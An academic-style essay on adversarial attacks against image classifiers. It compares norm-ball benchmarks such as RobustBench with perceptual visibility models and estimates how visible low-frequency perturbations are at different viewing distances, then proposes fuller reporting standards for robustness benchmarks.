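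Distances based on measurements of human vision have the opposite strengths. *ColorVideoVDP* (2024) builds on contrast sensitivity data and is differentiable, so an attacker could optimise against it as easily as against LPIPS. Unlike its predecessor, FovVideoVDP, it also registers changes below 1 cycle per degree. It matched human detection best in Hammou and colleagues' tests, partly because it uses the same *castleCSF* curve that served as the human reference. It scored lower than the AlexNet version of LPIPS on both masking tests. A version with a transformer network on top scored only 0.259 on detection. HDR-VDP-3, another model of human vision, did well on all three tests in the table, so it suits a visibility budget better than LPIPS does.

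Both models also account for screen brightness and pixels per degree, so a perturbed image file would have different distances on a phone and a desktop monitor. LPIPS gives the same distance for both because its only inputs are pixel values.

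## How norm-ball benchmarks score low-frequency attacks

Most benchmarks set a plain norm limit instead of using visibility thresholds or a learned distance. All images within that limit of the original form a norm ball. In one kind of test, an attack succeeds if it finds a misclassified image inside the ball, and researchers compare success rates. In the other, every attack gets the same number of attempts, and researchers compare the smallest norm each one reaches. Neither score depends on the frequencies an attack uses, so a smooth blotch and fine noise of equal norm count the same.

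### The budgets in use

The public RobustBench leaderboard ranks classifiers by robust accuracy, the share of test images they still label correctly under attack. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko et al., 2020) assumes an attacker who knows everything about the classifier, and runs the four attacks of AutoAttack in turn, each on the images still labeled correctly after the previous ones. Perturbations are limited to 8/255 in L-infinity norm or 0.5 in L2 norm on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and to 4/255 in L-infinity norm on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 classifier the paper lists at 8/255 correctly labels 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked ones, so the attacks turn about a fifth of its correct answers into errors.

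Many attackers can't see inside the classifier and can only send it images, called queries, and read its answers. *BlackboxBench* (Zheng, Yan and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 attacks of this kind. On ImageNet, it capped the perturbation at 0.03 in L-infinity norm or 3 in L2 norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. It allowed 10,000 queries for an untargeted attack and 100,000 for a targeted one. An attack does well if it succeeds often and needs few queries.

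Some attackers see only the predicted label, not the classifier's confidence. Their attacks start from an image that the classifier gets wrong and move it towards the original, so they are judged only by how close they get. For these attacks, Zheng and colleagues also plot the mean squared error (MSE, the square of the RMS change) against the number of queries.

*Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) allows between 100 and 1,000 queries and measures a perturbation by dividing its L2 norm by the L2 norm of the image. This ratio gives bright images a larger budget than dark ones. The adjustment is sensible, because the same change in grey levels produces more contrast on a dark background, but it does not account for frequency.

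The table converts each budget to the largest RMS change it allows. It includes the success limits from two studies of low-frequency attacks, one by Guo and colleagues and the other, *Guessing Smart*, by Brunner, Diehl and colleagues (2018).

| Comparison | Images | Budget | Largest RMS change (grey levels) | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustBench | CIFAR, 32 pixels | L-infinity 8/255 | 8 | full access |
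| RobustBench | CIFAR, 32 pixels | L2 0.5 | 2.3 | full access |
| RobustBench | ImageNet | L-infinity 4/255 | 4 | full access |
| Zheng and colleagues | ImageNet, 224 pixels | L-infinity 0.03 | 7.7 | 10,000 or 100,000 |
| Zheng and colleagues | ImageNet, 224 pixels | L2 3 | 2.0 | 10,000 or 100,000 |
| Guo and colleagues, label only | ImageNet, 224 pixels | MSE 0.001 (L2 12.27) | 8.1 | 30,000 |
| Brunner and colleagues | ImageNet, 299 pixels | L2 25.89 | 12.8 | 15,000 |

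On a common scale, the L2 budgets for ImageNet differ by a factor of six. The median observers in Sen and colleagues' experiment noticed unrestricted noise at 2 to 4 grey levels. Guo and colleagues' limit is two to four times that level, and Brunner and colleagues' is three to six times. An attack can therefore succeed under either limit with a perturbation that a careful viewer would notice whatever its frequency.

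### What the low-frequency restriction costs and saves

Guo and colleagues measured how much larger a perturbation has to be when it is restricted to low frequencies. They gave the Carlini-Wagner attack full access to an undefended classifier and used it to search for the smallest successful perturbation at several values of r, the fraction of frequencies kept along each axis.

| Restriction | Coefficients available | MSE | RMS change (grey levels) | Success |
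|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 150,528 | 2.78 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.3 | 100% |
| r = 1/8 | 2,352 | 6.94 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.1 | 100% |
| r = 1/16 | 588 | 1.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 | 95.5% |
| r = 1/32 | 147 | 1.56 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 | 56.0% |

Restricting an attack to low frequencies can't reduce the smallest norm that succeeds, because an unrestricted attacker could already use every low-frequency perturbation. At r = 1/8, the RMS change rises by a factor of 1.6. It is no higher at r = 1/32 than at r = 1/16, probably because the average covers only the images on which the attack succeeded, which were easier to attack.

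The size of the increase indicates how the classifier's sensitivity is distributed over frequencies. Let m be the classifier's lead for the correct label over its closest rival, and g the gradient of that lead. For a small change, the attacker closes the gap with an L2 norm of at least

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \frac{m}{\|g\|_2}$$

Under the restriction, only the low-frequency part of the gradient, g_low, helps, so the perturbation's squared norm grows by a factor of ‖g‖² / ‖g_low‖². At r = 1/8 the MSE grew by a factor of 2.5, which implies that about 40% of the gradient's energy lies in the lowest 1.6% of the coefficients. The MSE would have grown by a factor of 64 if the gradient had the same strength at every frequency, but it grew much less because this classifier responds strongly to low frequencies.

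A benchmark with a fixed norm ball does not measure even this modest difference in perturbation size. The averages of 1.3 and 2.1 grey levels are both far below the limit of 8.1 that Guo and colleagues use elsewhere, and both attacks score 100%.

Restricting perturbations to low frequencies helps an attacker who has to search by trial and error. When Guo and colleagues applied the restriction to the boundary attack, which sees only labels, the median number of queries needed to reach an MSE of 0.001 fell from 4,020 to 1,128. In a separate experiment with NES, a targeted attack that also uses the classifier's confidence, the median fell from 22,389 to 12,444 at an L-infinity cap of 0.03. These are the two- to fourfold reductions that the paper claims.

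Part of the larger saving comes from a change in the search procedure. The original boundary attack uses two queries per step, while the low-frequency version uses one because it keeps one of the step sizes fixed. Without that factor of two, the saving would be about 1.8, the same as for NES. Guo and colleagues found the fixed step size useful for the low-frequency version but don't report trying it on the original, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of using low frequencies.

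Brunner and colleagues obtained a similar gain with Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern. On 1,000 ImageNet images, they gave a targeted, label-only attack 15,000 queries. Drawing the search directions from Perlin noise instead of ordinary random noise raised the success rate from 33% to 57%.

### Norm needed times visibility per unit of norm

A perturbation's visible cost is the product of two things that benchmarks rarely separate:

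$$V = N \times v$$

N is the RMS change the attack needs, and v is how visible one grey level of that kind of perturbation is. Restricting the attack to low frequencies multiplies N by 1.6 at r = 1/8, so the perturbation becomes less visible only if v also falls below about 63% of its former value.

Whether it does depends on how far away the viewer sits. The following example compares Guo and colleagues' unrestricted and r = 1/8 attacks at two distances, under these assumptions:

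- The viewer sees a 224-pixel image at native size on a monitor with 96 pixels per inch, from 50 cm (33 pixels per degree) or 97 cm (64 pixels per degree).
- The background is plain mid-grey, so nothing masks the perturbation, and the observer is average.
- Only brightness matters, and sensitivity follows the parabola that Ahumada and Peterson fitted to the older grating measurements, with its peak at 5.5 cycles per degree, for stripes at any angle.
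- Each attack has the average RMS change in Guo and colleagues' table.
- The unrestricted perturbation has 40% of its energy in the r = 1/8 corner, as the gradient argument implies. Within the corner, and within the rest of the table, the energy is spread evenly.
- The eye combines patterns as in the weighted L2 budget, by adding the squares of their visibilities.

The unrestricted perturbation of 1.34 grey levels then consists of 0.85 in the corner and 1.04 elsewhere, since the squares add. The restricted one has 2.12 grey levels, all in the corner. With s for the average sensitivity in each region relative to the peak, the unrestricted attack has a visible cost of

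$$V = \sqrt{(0.85\, s_{\text{corner}})^2 + (1.04\, s_{\text{rest}})^2}$$

and the restricted attack has a cost of 2.12 times s_corner.

| | From 50 cm | From 97 cm |
|---|---|---|
| Average sensitivity in the r = 1/8 corner | 0.40 | 0.77 |
| Average sensitivity elsewhere | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Visible cost, unrestricted attack | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Visible cost, r = 1/8 attack | 0.85 | 1.63 |
| Ratio of restricted to unrestricted | 1.1 | 2.2 |

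From 50 cm, the low-frequency attack and the unrestricted attack are about equally visible. The low-frequency attack needs 1.6 times the norm, but each grey level of its perturbation is only 0.7 times as visible. From 97 cm, each grey level is 1.4 times as visible, which makes the low-frequency attack 2.2 times as visible overall. The visibility of the unrestricted attack hardly changes between the two distances, because moving back hides its fine detail but makes its smooth part easier to see.

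The result for 97 cm depends little on the choice of sensitivity curve. The ratio is still 2.2 to 2.3 with the steeper fit that Deng and Karam use, or with sensitivity kept flat below the peak as in Ahumada and colleagues' 1993 model. At 50 cm, the steeper fit gives a ratio of 0.9 and the flat curve gives 1.9. At that distance the corner ends at about 2 cycles per degree, where the models disagree.

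At r = 1/16, the calculation can't show which attack is more visible from 50 cm. Most of the frequencies the restricted attack uses are below 1 cycle per degree, outside the range of the fitted parabola. The restricted attack comes out less than half as visible as the unrestricted one if sensitivity keeps falling at these lower frequencies, but more than three times as visible if sensitivity stays flat.

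### When the restriction still pays

An attacker with full access to an undefended classifier gains little from restricting the perturbation to low frequencies. The restriction raises the norm needed to fool the classifier and, on a screen with many pixels per degree, makes each unit of norm easier to see. It is most likely to help when the viewer is close and the perturbation is very smooth, but no one has measured visibility thresholds for that case.

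The comparison changes when queries are scarce, because an unrestricted search may stop long before it reaches its smallest norm. Suppose a random search produces noise spread evenly over all frequencies. On the assumptions above, an r = 1/8 perturbation is 0.6 times as visible per grey level as that noise from 50 cm and twice as visible from 97 cm. To be no more visible than the noise from 97 cm, the restricted attack must reach half the noise's norm.

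Guo and colleagues' boundary attack comes close to doing that. The low-frequency version took a mean of 2,926 queries to reduce the RMS change to about 4.6 grey levels, while the original took a median of 4,020 to reach 8.1. The comparison is rough because it sets a mean beside a median and the attack chose r separately for each image. Still, it suggests that adjusting for visibility at 97 cm would shrink the saving from a nearly fourfold reduction in queries to a reduction of about a quarter. At 50 cm the full saving would probably remain.

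In one of Brunner and colleagues' examples, the ordinary boundary attack had an RMS change of 9.1 grey levels after 15,000 queries, and their version had 2.4. Their smoother perturbation has about a quarter of the norm, so it should be harder to see at either distance. But this is a single image, and the smoothness may not explain the whole reduction, because their version also concentrated the change where the adversarial and original images differed and used gradients from a substitute classifier.

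Restricting an attack to low frequencies clearly helps against defences that clean up the image first. Guo and colleagues attacked a classifier that compressed its input as a JPEG, and another that reduced it to 3 bits per value. The unrestricted boundary attack made no progress against either in 30,000 queries, while the low-frequency version reached an average MSE of about 0.001, a root-mean-square change of about 8 grey levels. Visibility per unit of norm hardly matters when the unrestricted attack fails, although a change of 8 grey levels would be visible in many photographs.

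Croce and colleagues exclude from RobustBench classifiers that randomise their decisions or have zero gradients, as happens when a defence rounds its inputs, because standard attacks give unreliable results on them. This makes the leaderboard more trustworthy, but it also removes a setting in which low-frequency attacks have their largest advantage.

Adversarially trained classifiers are a middle case. Sharma and colleagues found that low-frequency perturbations carried over well to defended models, and Zheng and colleagues offer a possible reason. They mapped the frequencies to which six classifiers respond. The undefended ones responded fairly evenly, except at the very lowest frequencies, which they mostly ignored. Adversarially trained ones concentrated on the frequencies that the others neglected. The restriction should therefore raise the norm less against a trained classifier. (An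 even response is hard to square with Guo and colleagues' table, which implies that an undefended ResNet-50 responds far more strongly at low frequencies. Their r = 1/8 corner may extend beyond the region that Zheng and colleagues call very low.)

### Two errors of the norm ball

A norm-ball score can count an attack as a success even if people would notice it. For the NES experiment, Guo and colleagues kept the lower half of the frequencies along each axis (r = 1/2). Viewed from 50 cm, these frequencies reach 8 cycles per degree, which includes the whole band that people see best. The cap of 0.03 allows a wave in that band to reach about twelve times its visibility threshold on plain grey. That wave and one that people can barely see both satisfy the cap, so the score treats them the same.

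This error affects the ranking of attacks as well as their scores. Zheng and colleagues varied the L-infinity cap and found that most attacks based on a substitute classifier improved at about the same rate as the cap grew. Four attacks that build meaningful structure into the perturbation did very well with a large cap but fell far behind with a small one. One of these attacks made the classifier label a picture of a dam a "jellyfish" and then a "bubble", but the bubble-like pattern took effect only after it had become obvious. A benchmark with a large cap would put such attacks near the top, partly because their perturbations are easy to see. Laidlaw and colleagues' volunteers likewise noticed some attacks far more often than others with similar success rates.

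The opposite error is to exclude changes that people would miss. Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, points out that a slight rotation or shift of an image is almost indistinguishable to people but has a large norm. If a photograph has an edge between values of 60 and 190, shifting it sideways by one pixel changes values along that edge by 130 grey levels, about 16 times the 8 levels allowed by a cap of 8/255. Hardly anyone would notice the shift without flipping between the two versions.

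Norm-ball tests also misjudge fine patterns, because the visibility threshold of the least visible DCT pattern is eleven times that of the most visible one. An attacker who used the higher threshold to make larger changes in fine detail would fail a norm-ball test, while one who made a smaller but more visible change at 6 cycles per degree could pass.

### The case for keeping the norm ball

Supporters of the norm ball can reply that a perturbation's visibility doesn't matter for judging a classifier. Croce and colleagues justify their budgets by arguing that the correct label should stay the same for every image inside the ball. A classifier that changes its answer within the ball has therefore made a mistake, whether or not anyone could see the perturbation. They describe robustness to small norm-limited changes as "necessary but not sufficient". On this view, the ball is a stress test,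 and its shape only needs to be simple enough for strong attacks to search thoroughly.

Many attackers also have no reason to hide. Borji gives the example of a face-verification system built to process millions of images without human checkers, so no one would spot a suspicious photograph. An attacker can also wait until nobody is looking. Borji argues that errors from visible perturbations matter as much as errors from invisible ones and may be more common. This fits the doubts Gilmer and colleagues raised about invisibility as a security requirement.

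The practical argument for norms is that they make results easier to compare. A norm is easy to compute and gives everyone the same number, whereas a visibility budget changes with the screen, the viewing distance and the choice of sensitivity curve. Comparisons between papers are already fragile. Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) report that public libraries often contain rewritten attacks that nobody has checked against the original code, and that researchers enforce computational budgets inconsistently. Adding a disputed model of human vision would create another source of inconsistency.

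The stress-test argument is sound for RobustBench, which ranks classifiers and doesn't mention invisibility in its justification. But the argument doesn't support the claim, often made in studies of query-based attacks, that a successful attack is hard to see. Zheng and colleagues write that the ball "ensures the imperceptibility of adversarial perturbations", and Guo and colleagues treat an MSE below 0.001 as imperceptible. Such claims need evidence that people have trouble seeing perturbations within the chosen limit.

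Borji's argument also undermines the use of a small norm ball. If attackers don't need to hide, there is little reason to limit them to changes of 4 or 8 grey levels, since people can recognise objects despite much larger ones. Borji therefore wants researchers to relax the bound. Anyone who keeps a small bound while denying that visibility matters needs another reason for choosing it.

Norm-ball benchmarks also test a narrow range of changes, so a high rank on the leaderboard is weak evidence of how a classifier copes with visible, smooth ones. Croce and colleagues compared four CIFAR-10 classifiers on 1,000 images with heavy simulated fog, which mainly adds smooth, low-frequency changes. The ordinary classifier was 74.4% accurate, while three classifiers trained to resist L-infinity attacks were 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% accurate. Adversarial training does help on average across many kinds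 of corruption, so fog is an exception, but low-frequency changes are the ones that matter here.

Comparability is a good reason to keep reporting the norm, but it doesn't justify reporting the norm alone. A norm also doesn't guarantee comparability by itself, since L2 budgets on ImageNet span a sixfold range.

### What a fair report would state

The norm should come with the image size, the pixel scale, the RMS change and the largest single change, so that readers can convert it. A curve of accuracy against budget is better than a result at a single limit, because the ranking of attacks can change as the budget grows. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) plots accuracy against both the perturbation budget and the attack strength, with up to 20,000 queries. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, all but one of the attacks that use the classifier's confidence succeeded on every image at a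 cap of 32/255, so a test at that cap alone would hardly separate them.

Researchers can easily report a perturbation's spectrum, since they already have the perturbation and one DCT gives the share of its energy in each band. The label "low-frequency" is too vague on its own because the masks in the literature cut off anywhere from about 0.5 to 8 cycles per degree for the same viewer. The number of image pixels per degree of visual angle is needed to convert the bands to cycles per degree, which models of human vision use.

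A benchmark entry for Guo and colleagues' r = 1/8 attack could report an average RMS change of 2.1 grey levels on 224-pixel images, 100% success against an undefended ResNet-50, and perturbation energy entirely below 2.1 cycles per degree along each axis when the image is 6.8 degrees wide. Readers could then see that the result for a viewer at 50 cm depends on the least certain part of the sensitivity curve.

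A perceptual distance also checks for masking, which the spectrum can't capture. For smooth perturbations, HDR-VDP-3 is better than SSIM, which barely responds to broad blotches, or LPIPS, which is weak on plain backgrounds. Researchers who optimised the attack against one distance should report a different one.

None of these numbers replaces an observer test, but a useful test can be small. A hundred forced-choice trials per condition give a standard error of about 4 percentage points near the 75% threshold. Zheng and colleagues found that average success rates barely changed between random sets of 1,000 images. Visibility depends heavily on the photograph, though, so the test set should include clear skies and plain walls as well as foliage.

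Observers should see the images each attack produces at the norm it needs. That measures how visible each attack is directly, without a sensitivity curve. A second set of images, with the perturbations scaled to equal RMS change, would isolate visibility per unit of norm and show whether a low-frequency attack looks worse because of its frequencies or only because it has to be larger.
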